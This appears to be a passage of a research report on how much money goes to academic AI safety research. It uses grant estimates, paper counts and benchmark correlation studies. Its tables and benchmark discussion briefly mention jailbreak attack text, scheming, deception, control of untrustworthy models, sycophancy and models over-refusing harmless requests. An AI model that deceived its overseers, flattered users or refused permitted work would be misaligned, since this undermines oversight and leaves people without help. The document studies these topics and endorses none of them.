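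The freeze covered fundraising, so more money would not have solved the problem. An institute inside a university needs the university to approve posts, contracts and grants, and a faculty may have little interest in an interdisciplinary group that does not teach its students. A funder that wants a safety institute to last should therefore ask the university for permanent posts, or at least a written commitment, before paying.

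Funding can also end because a donor fails. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, made about $32 million in AI safety grants between February and August 2022, by McAleese's estimate. The grants included $1.5 million for alignment theory under Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money.

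Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, were among the main funders of AI safety research in 2023, giving about $46 million and $30 million respectively. Losing either would have hurt narrow safety research far more than losing any one foundation would hurt computer science, which gets only 3% of its money from nonprofits of all kinds. Public funding spreads this risk only if it is steady, and NSF's budgets have not been steady in recent years.

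### From $1 million to $120 million

The lowest serious estimate of academic safety funding is McAleese's, at about $1 million a year. The highest in common use is $80–120 million, from applying the Federation's 10–15% share of grants to NSF's $800 million. Both estimates cover roughly the same period, and they differ mostly because they count different things.

McAleese counts only research on reducing risks from advanced AI, and leaves out fairness, privacy and disinformation. He also excludes academics whose safety research is funded by donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. The largest of these donors are Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He thinks they fund most of the academic safety groups he names, including CHAI, so his count excludes most of the field. It still includes work such as a doctorate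 on AI safety funded by a government scholarship.

He built a simple model of that remainder, which gives a range of $220,000 to $64 million a year. The lower bound includes only academics with ties to effective altruism, and the upper bound adds everyone else's contributions. From this range he chose $1 million as a conservative best guess, then added $10 million for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems to reach $11 million for 2023.

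The upper bound is about 290 times the lower one, so the model's estimate is very imprecise. The best guess of $1 million is close to the bottom of the range. It would pay for about five NSF research grants at the 2025 average of $192,400 a year, as reported by NSF. NSF alone made 5,800 new research grants that year. It seems unlikely that so few of the academics without effective-altruist money were working on alignment or oversight, although many who were would not have used those words.

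A smaller problem is that the $11 million includes all of NSF's programme for 2023. McAleese means to exclude Open Philanthropy's money, but Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the programme's cost. If it paid evenly over the two years, the figure should be $8.5 million.

McAleese also cites an earlier estimate that academia contributes about as much to AI safety as effective altruists do, because universities do so much research on neighbouring subjects, such as transparency and robustness, that the total is substantial even when heavily discounted. Matching effective-altruist funding at its 2023 level would put the academic contribution at nearly $80 million. The two estimates differ mainly over whether to count research that wasn't undertaken for the sake of advanced AI.

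The $80–120 million figure has the opposite faults. It includes fairness and privacy, and it depends on NSF's other directorates funding safety at the same rate as CISE, the only one in the Federation's sample, which they may not do. NSF's request for 2027 includes $655 million for AI but only $346 million for all of CISE, so at least 47% of the AI money would be outside CISE. The other directorates include engineering, education and the one that helps start-ups, and nobody has sorted their AI grants by aim.

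The table puts the estimates in order. The second row is an illustration, since CISE's actual part of the $800 million is unknown.

| What is counted | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Broad safety, if all of NSF's AI money follows CISE's 10–15% | $80–120m |
| Broad safety, if CISE has half the AI money and the rest of NSF funds none | $40–60m |
| Robustness and safety grants alone (6%), applied to all of NSF | $48m |
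| NSF's dedicated trustworthy-AI programmes | $20m |
| Narrow safety at universities without effective-altruist donors, 2023 | $11m |
| The same without NSF's programme | $1m |

Most of the gap between $120 million and $1 million therefore comes from three decisions: whether to include fairness and privacy, whether to count ordinary robustness research, and whether to look beyond programmes with a safety label. The upper half of the table is the better starting point for estimating how much NSF spends on making AI trustworthy, though its figures are based on one directorate. For public spending on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, the figures nearer the bottom are more relevant, but $1 million is probably too low even for 2023.

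McAleese's estimate of annual spending on academic research outside the NSF programme will probably soon be far too low. A single AI Forge project on human control of advanced systems would exceed it if funded at the first round's cap of $1.5 million.

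## Counts of publications

Published papers cover much more research than grant samples or budgets do. Nearly every paper has a public title and abstract, whoever paid for the work, and software can sort tens of thousands of them by topic. A count of papers therefore includes safety research that professors did under general programmes, as well as work for the Department of Defense, companies or foreign governments.

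Safety's share of papers matches its share of money only if a safety paper costs as much as any other. In the invented portfolio, a safety paper cost a quarter as much, so narrow safety research produced 11% of the papers with 3% of the money. Real costs probably vary at least as widely. A student can test a commercial chatbot's refusals with a small budget for access to the model, but training several language models to compare oversight methods may take months on a cluster.

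Papers also lag behind grants. A professor who wins a three-year grant has to hire students, do the research and get it through peer review, so papers from 2025 partly reflect awards from 2022 or 2023. As long as funding for safety is rising, its share of papers will tend to be lower than its share of new money. But researchers can change topic halfway through a grant, and then the papers change before funders' budgets do.

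One grant often yields several kinds of paper. Suppose a grant for more accurate image recognition leads to three papers on accuracy, two on interpretability and one on reading X-rays. The Federation of American Scientists would have put the whole grant under capabilities, while counting papers would put a third of its output under safety. Grants for other work probably often produce broad safety research, since such work tends to raise questions about robustness and interpretability.

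### Two per cent of all AI research

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* has the widest count. It reports that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, and that output grew by 312% over the period. Safety was still only about 2% of AI research, which implies a total of more than two million AI articles.

ETO's *Documentation* explains how ETO identified safety articles. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as relevant to safety or not. They then wrote 83 rules, most of them based on particular words, venues or dates, and used them to train a statistical model on a larger set of articles. In tests on articles that people had labelled, 73% of the articles the model marked as relevant to safety were relevant, and it found 80% of the relevant ones. Other researchers relabelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first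 label 75% of the time.

These test results may not hold for AI research as a whole. ETO's scores imply that about three in ten of the test articles were on safety, compared with about 2% of all AI articles, so even a low false-positive rate matters. If the model wrongly labelled just 1% of the two million other articles as safety research, about 20,000 of its 45,000 safety articles would be mistakes. Outsiders can't easily check this, because licences prevent ETO from releasing the underlying database.

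ETO counts safety in the broad sense, so narrow safety research was probably well under 2% in those years. Safety's share also varies widely by country. The news site Semafor, reporting on the first edition of the count, put it at 5% of AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of those by Chinese authors. The 5% is a better starting point for American universities than the worldwide figure, although it includes companies. The Chinese figure leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

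ETO has since published tables of the institutions that produced the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024. They are the leading universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a public research institute.

| Institution | Safety articles | Citations per article | Articles in the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90 | 126 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 57 | 145 |
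| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 51 | 83 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 74 | 86 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71 | 93 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84 | 87 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | 53 | 73 or fewer |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 28 | 73 or fewer |

Together these eight account for less than 7% of the roughly 56,000 safety articles that the tables imply. Safety research, broadly defined, is therefore spread across many institutions, and no single university could change the total by much. The tables don't give the number of AI papers each university published, so they can't show which one devotes the largest share of its work to safety.

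Citations are a rough guide to influence because a few papers receive most of them. Carnegie Mellon's 126 most-cited articles account for nearly four fifths of citations to its safety research. Tsinghua has more articles in the top tenth but fewer citations overall.

American authors contributed to 30% of safety articles in 2018–2023 and 21% in 2019–2024. Part of the fall is probably real, since Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024 and American output by 66%. However, ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes changes to how ETO records authors' institutions, which could also have affected the figures.

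### A steep rise at the leading conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences instead of in journals. A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety; reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class is for research on advanced systems and misalignment, so it is close to the narrow sense of safety, but it also includes interpretability and attacks on models.

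The 2,328 safety papers made up 4.2% of the total. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019, when the conferences accepted nine, to 8.3% in 2026, when they accepted 999. The 2026 papers account for 43% of all the safety papers. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year, but this probably has little effect on the share because the three conferences have similar shares.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found a similar rise at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The conferences accepted 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 2,182 (3.1%) were on safety.

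| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Silva and Oduro used a language model in two stages. The model first assigned every paper to a class and kept the doubtful cases. It then reread the candidate safety papers and dropped those in which safety was only a side note, which removed nearly a third of them. Without the second stage, the safety share for 2025 would have been about 8%.

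A model from another developer matched 98% of the first-stage decisions on whether to keep a paper. It matched 85% of the second-stage decisions, but two models would often match by chance at that stage because most papers passed. A human reviewer checked 34 second-stage disagreements and agreed with the original model on 29.

The two conference counts support each other less than their similar results suggest, because they cover many of the same papers, use nearly the same four classes and rely on language models from the same company, DeepSeek. If those models tend to classify papers on some other topic as safety, both counts of safety papers will be too high.

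Silva and Oduro also counted papers on AI ethics, such as discrimination, privacy and accountability. The share of ethics papers stayed at around 5–7% throughout, and in 2025 safety overtook ethics by 1,282 papers to 1,213. Together they made up about 12% of papers that year. This figure is a reasonable proxy for broad safety research, though it leaves out ordinary robustness research, which Silva and Oduro classed separately. It also falls within the 10–15% range that the Federation found for NSF's computing grants a few years earlier.

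Silva and Oduro are concerned that safety research has neglected racial harm as it has grown. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly due to the definitions, which put most papers on social bias in language models in the ethics class. Even so, money that a funder reserves for safety in this narrower sense would probably pay for very little research on discrimination.

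### What the new papers study

Most of the conference papers belong to a few subfields. The table gives the number of papers in each main subfield and that subfield's share of all safety papers in each count.

| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Resistance to hostile inputs | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
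| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards, such as filters | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Oversight of systems whose work people can't easily check | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
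| Biological risk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |

Few of the counted papers address the dangers that get the most attention in public debate. In Silva and Oduro's count, the last four rows add up to 28 papers in six years. Some of the missing work is in preprints, reports and blog posts, which neither count includes. The totals for small categories also depend heavily on how papers are sorted. Silva and Oduro put 91 papers in a separate category for tests of harm and trustworthiness, and some of those might have counted as tests for dangerous capabilities under the other scheme.

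A stricter count of narrow safety research, also from the table, includes only papers on alignment training, oversight, monitoring, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, deception or control. The three conferences have accepted about 780 such papers since 2019, a third of their safety papers and 1.4% of all their accepted papers. Even this count may be too high, because much alignment training also makes chatbots more useful, and such work is hard to classify.

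A fixed share of funding for safety would not necessarily fill the gaps in safety research. If new money followed the present mix, about half of it would go to interpretability and alignment training, and less than 1% to control. A funder worried about control would do better to issue a call for proposals on that subject.

### How 2% and 8% can both be right

The estimates differ in which papers they cover, in which years, and in what they count as safety.

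| Papers covered | Years | What counts as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI articles with an English title or abstract | 2018–2023 | Broad, without most privacy research | About 2% |
| Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Advanced AI, including interpretability | 3.1% |
| Ten conferences | 2025 only | Advanced AI, including interpretability | 6.4% |
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | Advanced AI, including interpretability | 4.2% |
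| ICLR and ICML | 2026 only | Advanced AI, including interpretability | 8.3% |

Most of the gap comes from the different periods covered. ETO's 2% is an average over six years ending in 2023, when safety was only 1.5% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count. The share rose steeply afterwards, so the 2% mostly reflects earlier research. The 8% covers only the latest year at two conferences.

The choice of venues also affects the counts. ETO includes AI research in every field, so a hospital's study of software for reading scans adds to its total. Papers at ICLR and ICML mainly present new methods, many of them for the language models that safety researchers now study. Reviewers at both conferences reject most submissions, and they may accept safety papers at a higher or lower rate than others.

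ETO's broader definition should raise its share, but its 2% is lower than the conference figures for 2025 and 2026, which exclude fairness and much ordinary robustness research. Under the narrower definition, ETO's share would have been lower still.

The number of papers counted as safety research can depend heavily on the definition used. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected papers that contained at least one of 216 keywords, then used a language model to identify those that were really about safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both.

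Pure safety papers thus made up 2.8% of Roytburg and Miller's collection, close to Silva and Oduro's 3.1%, but the two counts mostly include different papers. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in the ten-conference collection. The first-stage sorting had put only 27% of them under safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. The two schemes' labels matched for 81% of ethics papers.

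Roytburg and Miller define safety more broadly, but their keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, and they did not have the 2025 papers from ICML and NeurIPS. These differences happened to cancel out in the totals, so similar percentages are weak evidence that two analysts mean the same thing by safety.

Their study is also relevant to whether funders should set a single target for safety and ethics combined. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, more than 80% of collaborations were within one of the two fields. A fixed share for broad safety research would have to serve two communities that seldom work together, and each would have reason to worry that the other was getting most of the money.

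### From a share of papers to a share of money

If a fraction p of papers is on safety, and a safety paper costs k times as much as another paper on average, the safety share of the money is

pk/(pk + 1 − p)

The table applies this to Silva and Oduro's 6.4% for 2025.

| Cost of a safety paper, compared with others | Safety share of the money |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.7% |
| Half | 3.3% |
| The same | 6.4% |
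| Twice | 12.0% |
| 7.3 times | One third |

The range is too wide to be an estimate of spending, but it makes it very unlikely that safety, in Silva and Oduro's sense, receives a third of the money behind these papers. Each safety paper would have to cost more than seven times as much as the average for the rest. If ethics papers are included, raising their combined share of the papers to 12%, each would still have to cost about three and a half times as much. Adding ordinary robustness research would lower that figure further, so a one-third share of the money is harder to rule out under a very broad definition of safety.

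These figures cover all authors at the conferences, including those at companies. They leave out spending that never results in a conference paper, such as money for some large shared datasets, computing clusters and failed experiments.

### University papers and company papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) with five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Between January 2020 and March 2025, these institutions published 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The researchers used keywords and then a language model to find the 1,178 of these papers that were about safety and reliability.

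| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 795 | 383 |
| The same, with joint papers divided by authorship | 438 | 255 |
| Safety share of generative AI papers, divided by authorship | 12% | 16% |
| Citations per generative AI paper | 22 | 78 |

The universities published about twice as many safety papers as the companies, but the companies' papers were cited more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. The companies' lead is probably even larger than the data show, because the data leave out an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations on training models to follow instructions.

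The 12% for universities is not comparable with ETO's 2% because it covers only generative AI at six leading universities and uses a very broad definition of safety. Strauss and colleagues include privacy, security and the use of benchmarks to assess what a model can do, so a new test of programming ability might count as safety research.

The 16% also doesn't show that companies devote more of their research to safety than universities do, because a company can publish its safety research and keep its best training methods secret, which raises safety's share of its published work. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite press reports that it was holding back research for competitive reasons. Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6% of its research computing power in one week in 2026, much lower than 16%. Computing power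 and papers are different measures, but one would expect a gap in this direction if companies publish selectively.

Company safety papers mostly concern alignment and tests before release, while research on ethics and bias comes mainly from universities. After dividing joint papers by authorship, the analysts counted 53 university papers and eight company papers on misinformation, and 53 and nine on medicine. This supports directing public money to subjects that companies neglect, although universities neglect some of them too. Only 16 university papers dealt with behaviour such as flattery or persuasion, and neither group published any on addiction to chatbots.

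### Who paid for the growth

The three-conference classification gives some evidence about funding. The analysts listed organisations, programmes and funders that specialise in safety, then searched each safety paper's first page and acknowledgements for their names. A language model checked whether each match was a real connection or just a mention. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a connection to a name on the list, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the analysts could obtain.

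Papers without a link therefore account for about 800 of the 945 papers added between the two years, or 85% of the growth. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of narrow safety research according to budget records, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers over the whole period. The next philanthropic funder on the list appears in ten.

The most likely sources of funding for the other 804 papers are general government grants, universities' own funds and companies, which pay for most computing research. The grant samples support this, since most of NSF's safety money went through general programmes.

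The speed of the increase also suggests that most of the new safety papers came from people who already had money and changed subject. In Silva and Oduro's count, safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew attention to language models. A professor who applied for a safety grant in early 2023 would have needed to win it, hire students, do the research and submit a paper by about the middle of 2024, which a few may have managed.

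Ordinary research money may not have paid for all the papers outside the 150. The list of safety organisations is incomplete, and the analysts estimate that they missed about 10% of the links between papers and the organisations on it. Correcting for the missed links would raise the share only to about 17%. Unreported funding is a bigger problem. Only about 15% of the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues examined gave the type of funder, so a safety foundation could have paid for some of the 804 papers without being named in them.

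Company papers also make the counts harder to interpret. According to ETO, Microsoft and IBM each produced more than 200 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, and Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba each produced more than 100. A paper from a company missing from the list would look the same as one that a university had paid for, so an increase in such papers would be little evidence of a change in universities' budgets.

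A linked paper may also have received most of its money from elsewhere. The analysts recorded Google DeepMind on 107 papers, but it led only 42 of them, and many of its co-authors were at universities. If NSF paid a professor's three students while a safety foundation paid for some computing time, the paper would still be among the 150.

The conference counts also support the view that McAleese's estimate of $1 million a year is too low. The estimate covers academic work on advanced AI in 2023 and excludes NSF's safety programme and donors linked to effective altruism. Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers that year. If three quarters of them had no link to the safety organisations, as in the three-conference count over all years, and half of those came from universities and fitted McAleese's definition, $1 million would have had to pay for 60 papers. That is about $17,000 per paper,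 less than a doctoral student usually costs for a year in the United States.

Safety's share of papers rose more than tenfold between 2020 and 2025. If ordinary research funding paid for most of that growth, it happened without a general rule reserving a third of research budgets for safety. Researchers had other reasons to move into the field, including new models to study and more interest from conferences and employers. Growth of this kind would weaken the claim that safety research can grow only if funders set money aside, but it could also reverse if interest moves elsewhere. Matching the 804 papers to grant records would show how much of the work depends on general programmes and would be at risk if they were cut.

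## Tests of whether safety research can be told apart from capabilities research

The counts of papers classify research by subject, and a funder enforcing a fixed share would probably classify grants in much the same way. But a project on a safety subject can turn out mainly to make AI systems more capable. If a third of a budget depends on the label, the funder needs a way to identify such projects.

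*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes judging research by whether it improves safety relative to general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks. The paper argues that greater capability can help or harm safety, because a more intelligent system avoids some mistakes but can do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. A higher safety score is therefore weak evidence of lower risk if the same change also made the system more capable.

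### Measuring a method against the trend

Their example is anomaly detection, noticing that an input is unlike anything in a model's training data so that the system can stop or call a person. They plotted the anomaly detection scores of image models against their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. More accurate models tended to detect anomalies better, even though nobody had trained them to do so. This trend shows how well a model can be expected to detect anomalies because of its accuracy alone.

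A researcher with a new method then measures both scores and compares them with the trend. The table uses invented figures and assumes a trend in which a six-point gain in accuracy comes with a three-point gain in anomaly detection.

| Model | Accuracy | Anomaly detection | Expected from accuracy | Gain beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| With a method for accuracy | 76 | 83 | 83 | 0 |
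| With a method for detection | 70 | 86 | 80 | 6 |
| With a method that improves both | 76 | 86 | 83 | 3 |

The method for accuracy raises the safety score by three points but fails the test, because any equally accurate model would have scored as well on safety. The method for detection and the method that improves both pass, but the latter would fail the stricter standard Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest for more cautious researchers, which is to have almost no effect on general capabilities. Their real plot shows that researchers can improve anomaly detection without a substantial gain in accuracy.

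The test needs a good measure of safety, a good measure of capabilities, and enough models to establish a trend. Image recognition had all three, but much safety research lacks at least one.

### How closely safety benchmarks follow general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to benchmarks for language models. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their proposal.

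The researchers put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and they used each model's value on it as that model's capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and the far smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

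Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the most capable models were also the safest, and −1 means they were the least safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in oversight research) | 0.89 |
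| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Answers questions written to fool older models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions (used in oversight research) | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Refuses harmful requests with machine-generated attack text added | −0.28 |
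| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low, and they conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks closely follow general capabilities. This doesn't mean half of safety research is capabilities research, because they left out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency, and interpretability is the largest subfield in both conference counts.

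Benchmarks with similar descriptions can have very different correlations with capabilities. ANLI and GCG both test models on hostile inputs, but ANLI scores follow capabilities closely and GCG scores do not. The correlation also depends on the scoring rule. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration on a single knowledge test, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

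The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and assigns 60% confidence to every answer, while another answers 90% correctly and assigns 95%. Only the first is perfectly calibrated, but the second gets the better Brier score, about 0.09 against 0.24 (lower is better). A developer could improve this "safety" score just by training a more accurate model.

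The high correlations are more certain than the low ones. With 26 models, the 95% range for TruthfulQA runs from about 0.6 to 0.9, but the range for Discrim-Eval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.6. The true ranges are probably wider, because several of the models come from the same developers.

A correlation across models is also weak evidence about a particular project. If a professor makes one model more truthful without changing its other abilities, the work passes Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, even though TruthfulQA scores correlate closely with general capabilities across models. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such fair comparisons. They note that Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison.

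Comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), raise a more basic objection. More capable models also tend to be newer, so their developers may have used better safety methods, which would produce a correlation even if capability did not itself improve safety. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing models with unusual safety training. A co-author of the study replied that the correlations are not causal and may change, but are a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist in larger models.

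### Later tests

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the finding that some safety properties correlate with capabilities and others don't. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by asking a model a neutral question to establish what it treats as true, then checking whether it contradicts that answer under pressure. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Truthfulness research could therefore pass or fail the test depending on whether it improved honesty or accuracy.

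*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ability and their tendency to avoid dangerous actions. It measured ability by LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, which Ren and colleagues had treated as an alignment benchmark under its earlier name. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models either are easier to attack or misbehave more.

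"Safety" is also probably not a single property that a funder could measure. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the differences between models. Three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, and models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

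General capability is closer to a single quantity. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component explained 79.4% of the variation in recent models' capability scores. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a second component that separates models with strong coding but weak vision and mathematics from the rest. A single capabilities score could therefore miss some of the gains from a project that improved only coding.

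Small samples are a serious problem for this kind of evidence. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides which were unsafe. In the first nine models, the share of harmless records judged correctly had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge. In 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. When the score also counted how many unsafe records the models caught, the correlation in the same 20 models was 0.71.

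### Learning from human feedback

Learning from human feedback is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities research. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict their choices, and then adjust the language model to give answers the second model rates highly. Alignment researchers developed the method to teach systems goals that are difficult to write down, but it also made chatbots much better at following instructions, and companies now use it widely in their products.

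Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training on people's preferences in tasks such as summarising and programming can amount to making models generally more intelligent, because "users prefer smarter models". The high correlation for MT-Bench supports their argument. Defenders of this training reply that what a system can do differs from how reliably people can direct it, and that a powerful system which ignores instructions is dangerous. The MT-Bench result shows only that a test of preferred answers fails to separate the two, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

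When people train a model by judging its answers, the behavior they reward probably matters more than the method in classifying the project as safety or capabilities research. The project is close to capabilities research if they reward correct code, but the case for calling it safety research is much stronger if they reward the model for admitting ignorance or refusing to help with a weapon. In many projects, people reward both kinds of behavior.

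Suppose a professor asks for $750,000 to train a model on human feedback so that it follows instructions more closely, writes better summaries and gives fewer harmful answers, with a third of the money for each aim. A funder might apply any of three rules. The strictest comes from the call for proposals for NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023), which excluded projects that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics".

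| Funder's rule | Likely class | Counted as safety |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude safety that is mainly a by-product of better performance, as in NSF's call | Capabilities | $0 |
| Include alignment research, as in ETO's definition | Safety | $750,000 |
| Divide each grant by its aims | One third safety | $250,000 |

If each funder has an AI budget of $7.5 million, including this grant, and spends $1.75 million on other safety research, its safety share is 23% under the first rule, 33% under the second and 27% under the third. Only the funder using ETO's definition would meet a requirement to spend one-third of its AI budget on safety, although all three fund the same research.

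### How a quota rewards relabelling

Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers may describe capabilities work as safety research to appeal to funders. They don't measure how often this happens, but reserving a fixed share of grants for safety would increase the financial incentive to do it. In the earlier example, an agency received ten safety proposals and 90 others and reserved seven of its 19 grants for safety, which gave safety proposals a 70% chance of success and the rest 13%. For a professor asking for $500,000, the safety label would raise the expected award from about $67,000 to $350,000.

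Other professors would notice the advantage. If rewriting a proposal took no effort and reviewers could not detect it, about 27 of the 90 would switch before the advantage disappeared. The agency would then choose seven winners from 37 proposals, only ten of them really on safety. On average, about two of the seven grants would go to those ten, the same number as before the rule. The agency could report that 37% of its grants went to safety even though the amount of safety research had not changed.

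Researchers may relabel capabilities work as safety work in good faith. For example, a professor may believe that improving a model's reasoning makes the model safer, and research on benchmarks shows that a test can easily support that belief.

### Criteria, reviewers and results

A funder can make relabelling harder by stating what it will not pay for. NSF did this, and also required applicants to define safety for their system, state the conditions in which it would hold and explain how they would verify it. It returned proposals that lacked these sections without reviewing them. Such rules stop the most superficial relabelling, but applicants soon learn what to write, and somebody still has to decide whether a project's safety benefit is "primarily" a by-product.

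Stated criteria can also exclude work that should qualify. NSF's call ruled out research on protecting systems against adversaries, even though resistance to attacks like GCG doesn't simply improve with capabilities. A university group working on such attacks could pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's test and still be ineligible.

Hendrycks and Mazeika provide a questionnaire for researchers to assess their own work. It asks, among other things, whether the work advances reasoning, planning or helpfulness. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes a completed version, in which the authors conclude that their paper promotes safety more than it hinders it. They may well be right, but applicants competing for money have little reason to conclude that their own work does more to hinder safety.

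Independent reviewers have less reason to be generous. If they caught four in five relabelled proposals and the agency rejected those outright, only one or two of the 90 professors would gain by relabelling, and nearly all seven reserved grants would go to real safety projects. But if the agency moved the proposals they caught into the general competition, professors would lose nothing by trying it. Outright rejection deters relabelling better, although it is harsh on honest applicants with borderline projects.

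Reviewers may struggle to be that accurate. People who labelled articles for ETO agreed only 75% of the time, and Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks correlate with capabilities. They also warn that people tend to accept work as safety research because a well-known safety researcher wrote it. Hiding applicants' names would help, but reviewers in a small field can often guess them.

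A funder could instead score results by requiring grant holders to test the same model on both safety and capabilities before and after their changes. This is the most direct use of the test, but the results arrive after the money has been spent. The funder could use them to decide on renewals, although that might discourage risky projects and would not suit theoretical work.

Scores can also reward the wrong behaviour. On R-Judge's main measure, a model that calls every record "unsafe" gets 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested, because the measure gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant failures in how they measure risk. A funder would need to use several measures and keep some secret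 until the project ended.

### Safety research that needs capable systems

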